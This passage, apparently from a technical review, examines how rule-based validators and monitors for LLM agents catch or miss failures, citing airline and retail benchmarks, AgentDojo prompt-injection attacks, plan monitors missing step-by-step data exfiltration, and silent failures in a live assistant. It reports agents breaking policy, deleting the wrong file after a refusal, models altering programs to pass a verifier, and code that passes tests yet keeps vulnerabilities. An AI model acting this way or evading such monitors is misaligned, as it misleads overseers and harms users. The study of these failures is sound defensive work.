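The airline policy says "Basic economy flights cannot be modified," but it still lets these passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights. One tool changes both flights and cabins, so a rule based on that clause blocked cabin changes too. In the successful recorded runs, the rule would have refused 15 calls, all for cabin-only changes. At least four of those refusals were wrong. A model judge flagged the other 11 calls for different reasons, such as how the agent had presented the price.

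The team also had 16 hand-written airline rules, which blocked all 228 calls that the model-written rules blocked in the recorded runs. Both sets contained the same mistake about cabins, so comparing them could not reveal the false alarms.

### Violations with and without the rules

The team used the hand-written airline rules, and a similar set of 11 for the retailer, mainly to count violations. They checked every call that changed a record against these rules, first in runs with no rules enforced and then in runs with the model-written rules enforced.

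| | Calls that changed records | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no rules | 353 | 234 | 66.3% |
| Airline, with rules | 116 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Retail, no rules | 611 | 188 | 30.8% |
| Retail, with rules | 582 | 40 | 6.9% |

The airline rates have very different denominators because the rules stopped most changes from going through. Both conditions ran the same tasks the same number of times, so the counts are easier to compare. Violations fell from 234 to 3 and from 188 to 40.

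Both counts cover only the clauses that the team had written as reference rules. An audit found that the retail set missed some refunds to the wrong payment card and some exchanges of an item for itself. After the team added two rules and counted again, the violation rate with enforced rules rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. A model judge that read the full policies flagged another 14 calls in the audit sample under clauses that neither reference set contains.

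The rates also depend on how one reads the policy. Most violations in the unprotected runs were changes the customer had not confirmed, and the reference rules require a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover a list of announced changes, the unprotected rates drop to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the retailer, and the rates with enforced rules are 2.6% and 5.3%.

By the sorting test, 42 of the 43 remaining violations are specification errors. All three airline violations concern baggage charges, which no enforced rule covers. In retail, 21 fall under the two clauses added after the audit, and 5 under a requirement to look up the order first. Another 13 occurred because a confirmation rule does not cover the tool for changing a customer's address. The last violation is a call that got through in the live run, although the rules block it on replay, which suggests a problem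 in the code or in the data it had at the time.

Most of these violations look like failures that the enforced rules don't catch. On the recorded unprotected runs, the enforced rules would have caught 228 of the 234 airline calls that the reference rules reject (97%) and 153 of the 190 in retail (81%), a count that includes two lookups. They would have missed 6 calls in airline and 37 in retail. The live runs had similar numbers of violations, 3 in airline and 40 in retail, so there is little sign that the rules caused the agent to commit new ones.

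They did not noticeably reduce the number of completed tasks either. Success on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6% for the airline agent and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% for the retail agent, and both changes could be due to chance. The benchmark had also overcounted the unprotected retail agent's successes, since 52 of the 239 included a violation. Its share of runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, although nearly all of this gain disappears if one "yes" can cover several changes.

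In this small test, enforcing the 16 hand-written airline rules gave a success rate of 42.8%, slightly below the 47.6% for the model-written ones.

### When the rules block legitimate work

The results were much less favourable on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the documents and messages that an agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings and had the model turn each one into rules.

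| Setting | Successful attacks, no rules | Successful attacks, with rules | Ordinary tasks completed, no rules | Ordinary tasks completed, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The main rule in each setting allows an action only if the user named its target or, in banking, if the target appears in the payment history. This suits payments, where the user usually says whom to pay. On Slack, however, a user might ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted. The agent finds the link by reading a message, which is also how it would find an attacker's link. The rule cannot distinguish the two cases, so it blocks both.

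Failures clearly moved into the specification here. The Slack rules stopped every attack but also blocked most of the agent's ordinary work. If one task in 100 contained such an attack, the rules would block about 107 legitimate tasks for each attack they stopped. The banking rules would block about 18, though the drop in completed ordinary banking tasks is small enough to be due to chance.

Much of the drop in completed tasks on Slack came from a repair to the rules. An earlier version checked a field called "recipient" on tools that have no such field, so those rules never refused anything and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. The system replaced this condition with a broader one that checks any target. Successful attacks fell to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The policy's effect on ordinary tasks had not shown up earlier because the original rules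 failed to enforce it.

One run shows how a refusal can lead to a new error. A user in the office setting asked the agent to delete file 11. The rules blocked the deletion, and the agent deleted file 1 instead. The number 1 appeared in the user's request only as a list number, but the code accepted it as a file name. The run included an attack, and no ordinary run in that setting had an unrequested deletion.

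### Errors that no rule covers

The same problem of missing evidence appears in *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitor that checks an agent's whole plan before any tool runs. The monitor combines nine fixed rules with a scan for passwords and sensitive files. A small statistical model adds a risk score, which mainly affects whether the monitor blocks a plan or asks a person to confirm it.

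They tested the monitor on plans built from their own templates, then on 200 plans that they wrote without using the rules' vocabulary. Counting any response other than "allow" as a rejection gives these results:

| | Unsafe plans allowed | Safe plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans from the team's templates | 6 of 103 | 1 of 25 |
| Plans written without the rules' vocabulary | 23 of 165 | 16 of 35 |

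All six misses in the first row were plans that triggered few or none of the rules. Both kinds of error are more common in the second row. A test set that shares its vocabulary with the rules can therefore make a specification look far more complete than it is.

Another test used 95 conversations in which no single step looks dangerous. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, summarise it, and then send the summary to an outside address. When the monitor judged each step separately, it caught none of the 95 critical steps. Hossain and colleagues then gave it a record of the session, including which sensitive items the agent had already seen, and it caught all 95 and allowed all 25 harmless conversations. This shows that the monitor had lacked data that the system could easily supply. However, the team wrote these conversations around four patterns and added session data to match,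 so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle other patterns.

Missing data was also the problem on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones. Both tasks in a pair often use the same tools, and the monitor's input included the tools but not the request. It flagged about 124 of 176 harmful tasks and about 120 of 176 harmless ones. Adding the request would supply the missing data, but a fixed rule would then have to recognise intent in free text.

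More evidence can also create failures. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) wrote rules for deciding whether an agent may install a third-party tool. The rules classified 14 of 16 tools correctly using each tool's description, system calls and observed effects. Adding source code analysis revealed more risky behaviour but also made the rules block more harmless tools with powerful functions.

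Their experiment assumes that the software evaluating the policy works correctly and that no tool can tamper with it, so it tests only whether the policy itself is right. In 20 test scenarios for tools already in use, the complete policy gave the right verdict every time, and results got much worse without the rules about combinations of tools. Software that works correctly would still have enforced that incomplete policy without reporting an error. With only 20 scenarios, the complete policy could plausibly have an error rate of up to about 16%.

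### Repairing rules from their errors

If failures end up in the rules, a team can at least edit the rules. How much editing they need depends on who wrote them and for what purpose. AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a system for writing and enforcing rules on agents. According to Yu and colleagues, AgentSpec rules written by a model had 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall on agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. If recall is taken as the share of unsafe cases the rules catch, then for every 100 unsafe cases they would miss about 29 and raise about three false alarms. Most of their errors are therefore missed cases, which a team is unlikely to find by reading the existing rules.

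Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, start from expert-written AgentSpec rules and repair them automatically. Their method needs a set of recorded runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It works in a loop:

1. Apply the current rules to the labelled runs and collect the misses and false alarms.
2. Search for the conditions that best separate the missed unsafe runs from the safe runs that the rules rejected.
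3. Use those conditions to generate edits, such as adding an exception, dropping a condition or adding a new rule.
4. Keep the edit that gives the best overall result on the labelled runs, and repeat until nothing improves or the loop reaches a set limit.

In the worked example, a rule rejects any script that connects to a network. It wrongly rejects nine scripts that only install software packages, so the method adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that steals passwords, because that script connects through another program. To catch such scripts, the method adds a second rule that rejects any script that reads credentials and contacts an outside host.

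| Rules | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Code agents, expert rules | 31 | 1 |
| Code agents, after repair | 2 | 0 |
| Household robots, expert rules | 0 | 35 |
| Household robots, after repair | 4 | 3 |

The expert rules made opposite kinds of errors in the two settings. For the robots, the repair removed 32 misses and added four false alarms, which is worthwhile if a false alarm only delays a household chore.

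These counts are probably too optimistic. Ma and colleagues describe them as results on held-out runs, but the robot figures cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset. In a separate test, they used 70% of the runs to repair the rules and tested them on the rest. Coverage was 92% for code agents, with no false alarms, and 89% for robots, where one in five rejected runs was safe. The safe code runs were also easy for this method because their prompts asked for operations that would not meet the rules' conditions.

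The method can combine only its existing conditions, which number between 16 and 24 in each setting. If none of them separates a miss from the safe runs, someone has to write a new condition or give the rules more data.

Labels may be harder to get than edits. The paper suggests using the decisions people make when an agent asks them to approve a borderline action as labels. Those decisions suffer from verification bias, because an agent doesn't ask about an action that its rules have already accepted. They will include many false alarms but few misses, so repairs based on them would gradually make the rules more lenient.

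### Programs that provably meet a weak specification

Formal verification is the extreme case of fixing the code and leaving the specification unchanged. A verifier proves that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. If the verifier is sound, any remaining failure comes from the specification or from something outside the proof.

A specification for a small program has a precondition, which limits the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the result. In one example, the program swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. A model wrote a postcondition requiring only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, which would allow "a" to become "Q". Its precondition also excluded valid inputs such as "+". The verifier accepted this specification because the program meets it.

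*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examines 14,936 specifications of short Java programs that had passed a verifier. Most came from language models and the rest from two older tools. The team tested each specification with correct results from a reference program and with planted wrong results, much like a mutation test of a validator.

| Property | Share of verified specifications |
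|---|---|
| No postcondition at all | 22.7% |
| The model had changed the program | 5.6% |
| Accepts at least 75% of the correct results | 65.2% |
| Rejects at least 75% of the wrong results | 40.1% |
| Does both | 35.6% |

In the last three rows, an output counts as a failure if its specification has no postcondition or if the program was changed. In 1,888 cases the output contained no specification, and the verifier passed it because there was nothing to prove.

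The verifier accepted specifications from Houdini, one of the older tools, for 94% of the programs in one benchmark, the highest rate of any tool. But only 2% of the programs got a specification that met both 75% thresholds. Houdini starts with many candidate statements and removes those that the verifier disproves. A verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory preconditions remain. Of Houdini's verified specifications with a postcondition, 91% had a precondition that rejected every valid input.

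This is similar to the login rule that blocked the login tools. People notice within minutes when a rule in a live validator blocks everything, but the same defect in a proof looks like success, because any statement about inputs that cannot occur is true.

Specifications improved when Misu and colleagues gave coding agents better feedback, with separate scores for the precondition and the postcondition that showed whether each was too strict or too weak. For OpenAI's Codex, the share of programs with a verified specification that met both thresholds rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on another. Claude Code improved from 52% to 62% on the first benchmark, but the share of its specifications that passed the verifier fell from 86% to 74%.

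The scores depend on a reference program that already gives the right results, which a team with a deployed LLM does not have.

### Do validators merely relocate failure?

The airline results are the best evidence against the claim that failures move into the specification. Violations fell from 234 to 3 on the same tasks, and the agent completed at least as many tasks as before. If the rules had only moved failures, blocked or abandoned tasks should have replaced the violations, but the four refusals known to be wrong are far too few to account for the drop. The retail results support the same conclusion, though 40 violations remain.

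Of the 43 remaining violations, 42 were specification errors, but this does not show that failures moved into the specification. When a validator enforces its rules correctly, nearly every error that gets past it must be one that the rules don't cover. The share of specification errors would therefore be close to 100% however many failures the validator had removed.

The Slack results are the best evidence for the claim. The rules replaced a 70.5% attack success rate with a 76-point loss in ordinary work. They were no worse in form than the banking rules, but they could not distinguish a legitimate link from a malicious one, so catching more errors meant blocking more correct work. Failures are likely to move into the specification whenever a team makes a rule stricter without giving it evidence that distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones.

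Defenders of fixed rules reply that people can at least read and repair a written rule, unlike the weights of a model. Ten practitioners in the study by Ma and colleagues agreed, rating the repaired rules 4.83 on a five-point scale for ease of modification, compared with 2.73 for a language model that classified the same runs. These ratings measure confidence, and the participants did not have to find errors in the rules. The Python programmers described earlier did poorly when they had to spot incorrect conditions.

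The reply is strongest for structural defects. Code found the login deadlock from the rule and a list of tools, before any customer encountered it. Finding the reversed payment rule also required recorded conversations. The cabin rule is a harder case because the people who wrote the reference rules had misread the policy in the same way as the model. Rereading the rule would not have helped them. A review of individual refusals against the full policy exposed the mistake.

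Repairs can also move failures, as they did on Slack and, to a small extent, with the household robots. Detecting this would require a rerun on correct outputs.

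## Tracking misses in a running system

The refund shop may learn about a miss weeks after the payment, from a complaint, an audit or an employee's correction. To use that information, it has to find the output and work out why the validator accepted it.

### What to record

For every attempt, the shop can store:

- the customer's request and the model's raw output
- the data the validator read, such as the order record, as it stood at that moment
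- the verdict of each rule, with "did not run" as a separate value
- the versions of the validator, schema, prompt and model
- the attempt number and any error message sent back to the model
- any later correction or complaint, with its date

Error messages can't replace the raw output. The most common failure in Verma's data was JSON wrapped in markers that label text as code. The validator reported only that it couldn't parse the output. When Verma removed the markers from 681 such outputs, only 48% passed. The rest also broke another rule, usually a length limit, that was missing from the original error message.

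The dates matter because corrections arrive late. The number of known misses from March may still be growing in May, so a low count for the latest month doesn't mean that the validator has improved.

### Why complaints undercount misses

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes user feedback as "sparse and self-selected" and notes that it skews towards severe problems. For refunds, it also skews towards customers who lost money. Suppose that 60 of the shop's estimated 288 misses paid the customer too little, and that half of those customers complained but no others did. If the shop counted only those 30 complaints as misses, it would calculate coverage as 300 out of 330, or 91%, when the true figure was 51%.

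Public incidents show a similar delay. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 53% of 36 verifiable incidents as silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. This percentage can't be applied to all failures, because public records don't include failures that nobody has noticed.

A team can find more misses by running a slower, independent check on outputs that have already passed. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) did this with agent-written code in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*. They gave 150 security-related tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 valid traces, each recording one framework's attempt at one task. They then used a security scanner and a risk score to check the code that had passed syntax and functional tests. These checks flagged 252 cases, and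 manual review confirmed 170 of them as silent failures.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a protection that the task required. In 52 it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 it added a defence that an attacker could get around. One agent had to fix a program that built a shell command from user input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous command. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the code passed.

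The 170 failures are 16.5% of the 1,030 traces, but this is not the pass-through error rate, because the traces include code that failed the functional tests and the team reviewed only flagged cases. The team also chose tasks to find new patterns rather than to represent normal work.

Most of the systems with several agents had a reviewing agent, but it rarely flagged the weakness. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness, and these cases account for 107 of the 170 failures. All the agents used the same model, so they may have shared its blind spots.

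### Turning a miss into a test

When the shop confirms a miss, it can save the output, the stored data and the right verdict as a permanent test case. For the lamp mix-up, the case contains the customer's message, both orders, the fan's order number and the verdict "reject". The shop should add the correct refund for the lamp as a second case, because a new rule that rejects both refunds would otherwise look like a success. A third case could use the message "the shade is broken", which doesn't name the item.

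Anthropic suggests starting a test suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, and expects a suite that guards against old failures to pass nearly every time. A test for a miss that no rule could have caught, such as a false claim of damage, would fail on every run, so it belongs on a separate list of known gaps until the shop has better evidence.

### Eight weeks of silent failures

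*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of misses in a live system, a personal assistant that Wu owns and operates. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends summaries and answers through WhatsApp and Discord. By June 2026 it had 4,286 unit tests, which test pieces of program code, and 827 declarative checks, which enforce written rules about the system's files, settings and behaviour. Most of these test the software around the model, so the study covers much more than output validators.

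Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents that reached production while every automated indicator reported that all was well.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone skipped a setup step, or a diagnostic tool was blocked | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler |
| The software hid an error or its cause | 5 | An alert gave only an error code, without the reason: a used-up quota |
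| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | The model left out a line, so the code put every later value in the wrong field |
| An error became believable content | 4 | An error message turned into a false industry analysis |
| The production computer behaved differently from the development one | 1 | A monitoring script's own alarm didn't work on the production computer |

The false analysis began with one malformed character, which cut a request short. The server returned an error, and a logging function wrote it where the next step expected research notes. A model then treated the error messages as news and described a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine summary. The text looked like any other summary, so a check of its form would have passed it.

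The incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the system's output found about 70% of them, for instance because a summary looked shallow or a report hadn't arrived. A failing backup went unnoticed the longest. The operating system blocked access to the backup drive, even for the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results that looked normal.

Partway through the study, Wu went back over the first 15 incidents and considered whether the declarative checks could have caught them:

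| Finding | Incidents out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The checks that existed beforehand would have fully caught it | 0 (0%) |
| They would have given a partial warning | 2 (13%) |
| They had never covered that kind of problem | 12 (80%) |
| Checks added afterwards would at least half block a repeat | 13 (87%) |

The 0% is less striking given that the study included only incidents that the automated indicators had not flagged, which excluded any failure the checks stopped. The 87% is the operators' judgement of their new checks, not a count of repeat failures they blocked.

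Wu provides some direct evidence about repeated mistakes. Two days after Wu added a missing line of code to one script, an automated tool introduced the same mistake in eight others. Wu then began scanning the whole codebase for such mistakes, and reports no repeat of any problem that has its own scan, although some of the scans had been running for only a few weeks.

These findings come from one system on one computer. Its only human operator worked with Claude, which also helped build the system, investigate the incidents and write the paper. Nobody independent classified the failures. Wu acknowledges that an unusually attentive operator may have raised the 70% figure. The figure also excludes failures that were still silent when the study ended.

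### Proving a guard by sabotage

If a check never reports a problem, either there are no problems or the check isn't working. To tell which, Wu creates the fault that the check should detect, confirms that the check reports it, and then undoes the fault. This method is called proving a guard by sabotage.

The method exposed 67 declarative checks that did nothing. The program that ran them looked for their code under the wrong field name, so it ran an empty instruction, which always succeeded, and recorded a pass. This went on for months, until Wu sabotaged the target of a new check and the check still passed. Other checks searched the system's files for a piece of text and found it in their own code.

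Running planted errors through a copy of the validator before release tests its rules. Running them through the live system also tests whether the right version is running, whether outputs reach it, and whether a rejection stops the payment. The refund shop could set up a test customer whose account can't receive money. Each morning, it would send through one correct refund and, for each rule, one refund that breaks only that rule. An alert should go out if a bad refund passes or the correct one fails. The shop also has to mark these refunds as tests so they don't distort its records.

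### An automated reader of finished outputs

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a sequel, describes an attempt to automate some of the reading that had uncovered most of the incidents. Once a day, an "observer" checks the assistant's output against five fixed rules based on past incidents, such as a search for error codes in text meant for the user. If a rule flags something, a model judge reads the output and must support its verdict with exact quotations. Code discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the output and drops the accusation if none are left.

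Wu first tested the fixed rules on stored examples:

| Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Known failures | 6 of 6 |
| Failures of a kind that no rule covered | 0 of 4 |
| Correct outputs | 0 of 4 |

Wu had based the rules on past incidents similar to the known failures, so the first result mainly confirms that the rules work as intended. The sabotage test supports this, because each known failure passed once Wu switched off the rule that covered it. The observer is also limited, since only three of 24 labelled incidents were fully visible in the text it reads and five were partly visible.

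The trial in production was pre-registered, meaning that Wu fixed the rules for judging it before looking at the data. The observer first ran in shadow mode, where its verdicts had no effect. It could start affecting quality scores and alerts only if it met three conditions:

- no recurring false alarm remained unfixed
- it had either caught a real failure or raised no flags at all
- days without flags cost almost nothing

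A recurring false alarm about star ratings appeared on the day Wu connected the observer, and Wu fixed it before the official period began. The observer then ran for 26 days in shadow mode without flagging anything, which met the conditions. Its verdicts started to count in late July. It again flagged nothing during the trial, which was planned for 14 days but produced 12 usable ones because one day fell outside the recording rules and the computer was off on another.

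With no flags, precision (the share of flags that were right) can't be calculated, and the protocol ruled out reporting it as 100%. Twelve days without a flag could mean that there were no failures or that the observer couldn't detect them.

Over the following weeks, up to 5 October, the observer added 56 more records, none with a flag. But on 18 August, Wu noticed that a nightly summary had invented a category of source reliability and rated a social-media source too highly. None of the five rules could detect either mistake, so Wu added a sixth rule that day. This fits the result on stored examples, where the rules missed all four failures of a new kind.

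The observer itself had ten silent failures by the end of the trial:

| Failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| It looked for the job list in the wrong places and scanned only three disabled jobs for five days | The operator followed up an odd warning in its report |
| It read the first 2,000 characters of a document and reported that the document was cut off | The operator checked the original |
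| Preview runs wrote scores into the production records | Code audit |
| Its own tests added invented failures to the production history for about two months | Data check before the verdicts took effect |
| The program that started it never loaded the setting that would make its verdicts count | Test of the switch before using it |
| On the first day that verdicts were supposed to count, they had no effect on scores | Code audit |
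| It showed the judge's confidence that an output was fine as confidence that it was faulty | Code audit |
| If it failed to save its report, it still recorded success | Code audit |
| It twice accused a working duplicate filter of failing | The operator questioned its report |
| Its list of failure codes was out of date, so it could record a day of failed jobs as normal | Code audit |

The operators found several of these faults before they caused any damage. Normal operation of the observer revealed none of them. The pre-registered procedure helped with two, because it led Wu to inspect the data and the switch before relying on either. The first draft of the paper listed only eight failures, and Wu found the other two by comparing the draft with the record of code changes.

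### Noticing that a validator has broken

After the trial, Wu found more checks that reported no problem when they had failed. One scan for leaked passwords gave the same "no leaks" message whether it found nothing or failed to run. Another tool reported that a log was intact after someone had deleted the whole log.

A default value can also hide a failure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote the instructions for a model that rated code from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The model stopped returning usable ratings, and the software entered a 3 each time. The 3s happened to be closer to the human average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken instructions.

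The refund shop can catch such faults by comparing the number of outputs with the number of verdicts from each rule and raising an alert if any verdicts are missing. It can also monitor how often each rule rejects an output.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery*, tested this second idea on software that checks crystal structures. They first set normal ranges for statistics such as the number of files a validator rejects, with each range covering the values seen in 98% of 500 random batches. They then planted faults in the validators' results for nine batches of 200 files. In three, they gave 20 rejected files the scores of accepted ones. In the other six, they marked 6 or 12 accepted files as defective. They left another 15 batches unaltered, though some of these had unusual statistics for genuine reasons.

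All nine faulty batches had at least one figure outside its normal range, but a fixed rule that reran any validator with unusual counts also reran many that were working properly. The team's agent did better by rerunning the validator on a sample of the suspicious files. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faulty and unaltered batches, was 0.92. Another agent with the same tools chose its own checks and scored 0.82, mainly because it missed faulty files among the accepted ones. The planted faults affected between 3% and 10% of a batch, and smaller faults might not have pushed any figure out of range.

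Monitoring many figures also produces more false alarms. If ten independent figures each stay within their range 98% of the time, at least one will fall outside in about 18% of normal batches.

The total number of rejections may not reveal that one rule has stopped working. Suppose the refund shop handles 2,500 outputs a week and normally rejects about 100. If nothing changes, the weekly total will fall between roughly 77 and 123 in 98% of weeks. If a rule that usually rejects five outputs a week stops working, the total falls to about 95, which is well within that range. But the count for that rule falls to zero, which would happen by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks.

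Rejections can also fall because the model has improved. To check whether this is the reason, the shop can run last month's stored outputs and data through the live validator again. If the validator's version hasn't changed, it should give the same verdicts as before. None of these methods can reveal a missing rule.

### Changes that make an old estimate stale

An estimate of coverage applies only to the model, prompt, schema and customers that produced the sample. A small change can invalidate earlier tests, as happened with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three unrelated product changes in March and April 2026, each of which affected different users at different times.

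devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks* reports that one of the bugs was a prompt edit Anthropic made on 16 April, telling the model to keep its final responses to 100 words. Internal tests looked fine, but broader tests after the complaints showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic reversed the edit four days later.

Another change was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Willison (2026) reports that a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. Anthropic says the change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and automated verification. The company took over a week to diagnose the bug, partly because it affected only old sessions and because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The reviews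 and tests examined changes to the product, not individual outputs, but like a validator with a missing rule, they could miss faults they did not check for.

A provider can also update a model without telling the team that uses it, which Bajaj lists as a separate type of failure. For six of the nine models Verma tested, the provider's reply contained only a general model name, which doesn't identify a fixed version. The shop should therefore record the date of each call as well as the model name.

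A rule that used to work can start raising false alarms if the output format changes. In September 2026, one of Wu's quality checks discarded a correct report because the check relied on a ratio that had stopped making sense when the format changed four months earlier.

A change in the mix of customers can raise the pass-through error rate even if the software stays the same. In the earlier invented figures, 12.5% of accepted refunds went to customers with several recent orders, and 17% of those refunds were wrong, compared with 1% for everyone else. If these customers' share doubled to 25% during the holidays, the overall pass-through error rate would rise from 3% to 5%.

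### Retries that change correct fields

When a model retries after a validator rejects its output, it usually rewrites the whole object. Suppose the model chooses the lamp's order correctly but gives the reason as "shade broken", which the keyword rule rejects. On the second attempt, it might write "damaged" but also switch to the fan's order. The validator checks only the new output, so it accepts the wrong order.

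Retries can affect the earlier estimate, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose retries correct 200 of the 300 wrong outputs that the validator rejected, turn 40 into wrong outputs that pass, and leave 60 that the validator rejects again. Of the 100 correct outputs that it rejected, suppose 90 are still correct after a retry and pass, while 10 gain an error that the validator misses.

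| | First attempts | After one retry |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 9,312 | 9,602 |
| Wrong and accepted | 288 | 338 |
| Correct and rejected | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong and rejected | 300 | 60 |
| Coverage | 51% | 15% |
| Pass-through error rate | 3.0% | 3.4% |

The retries produce 290 more correct refunds and 50 more wrong ones. Coverage falls sharply, mostly because the model corrects many of the errors the validator caught. Anyone reporting coverage therefore has to specify whether the figure refers to first attempts or final outputs.

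*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) proposes limiting the damage by extracting information in stages and repeating only the stage that failed, which avoids rewriting parts that were already correct. This is a design argument, not a measurement of how often retries do harm. The shop could measure that itself by comparing each retry with the previous attempt and reviewing any change to a field that the error message didn't mention. Locking those fields would be risky, because some of them may have been wrong from the start.

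### A schedule for the refund assistant

Anthropic recommends running a test suite on a schedule and after any change to the files that guide an agent. The refund shop could combine these tests with new samples of live outputs:

| Trigger | Before the change goes live | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or a new version from the provider | Run all saved test cases; compare old and new outputs for the same stored requests | Label a new sample of accepted and rejected outputs in the first month |
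| Edit to the prompt | The same | Read 50 accepted outputs in the first week; label a full sample if a new kind of error appears |
| Change to the schema | Plant one error for each rule, to confirm that every rule still reads the right field | Compare each rule's rejections with its normal range every day for two weeks |
| Change to a rule | Run the old and new validators on stored outputs; read every output whose verdict changes | Send the test refunds through the live system at once |
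| New country, product line or busy season | Add test cases for the new types of order | Label a new sample, with customers who have several orders as a separate group |
| Change to the number of retries or the error messages | Run stored rejections through the new procedure | Report first attempts and final outputs separately; review fields that changed unexpectedly |
| No known change | – | Test refunds daily; 30 accepted outputs weekly; a full sample every three months |

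If the provider changes a model without notice, the shop can't test it beforehand. An unexpected shift in a rule's rejections or in the weekly reading should therefore trigger the same steps as a new model.

A change to a rule takes the least work to measure, because the shop can reuse its labelled sample. The sample can be reused only for first attempts, since the changed rule would reject different outputs and so lead to different retries.

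The weekly reading is mainly for finding new kinds of error. If 3% of accepted outputs are wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a 40% chance of containing no misses. Over three months, however, the shop reads about 390 outputs, nearly as many as the 400 in its original estimate. It can combine them into one sample if it chose them at random and nothing important changed during that time.
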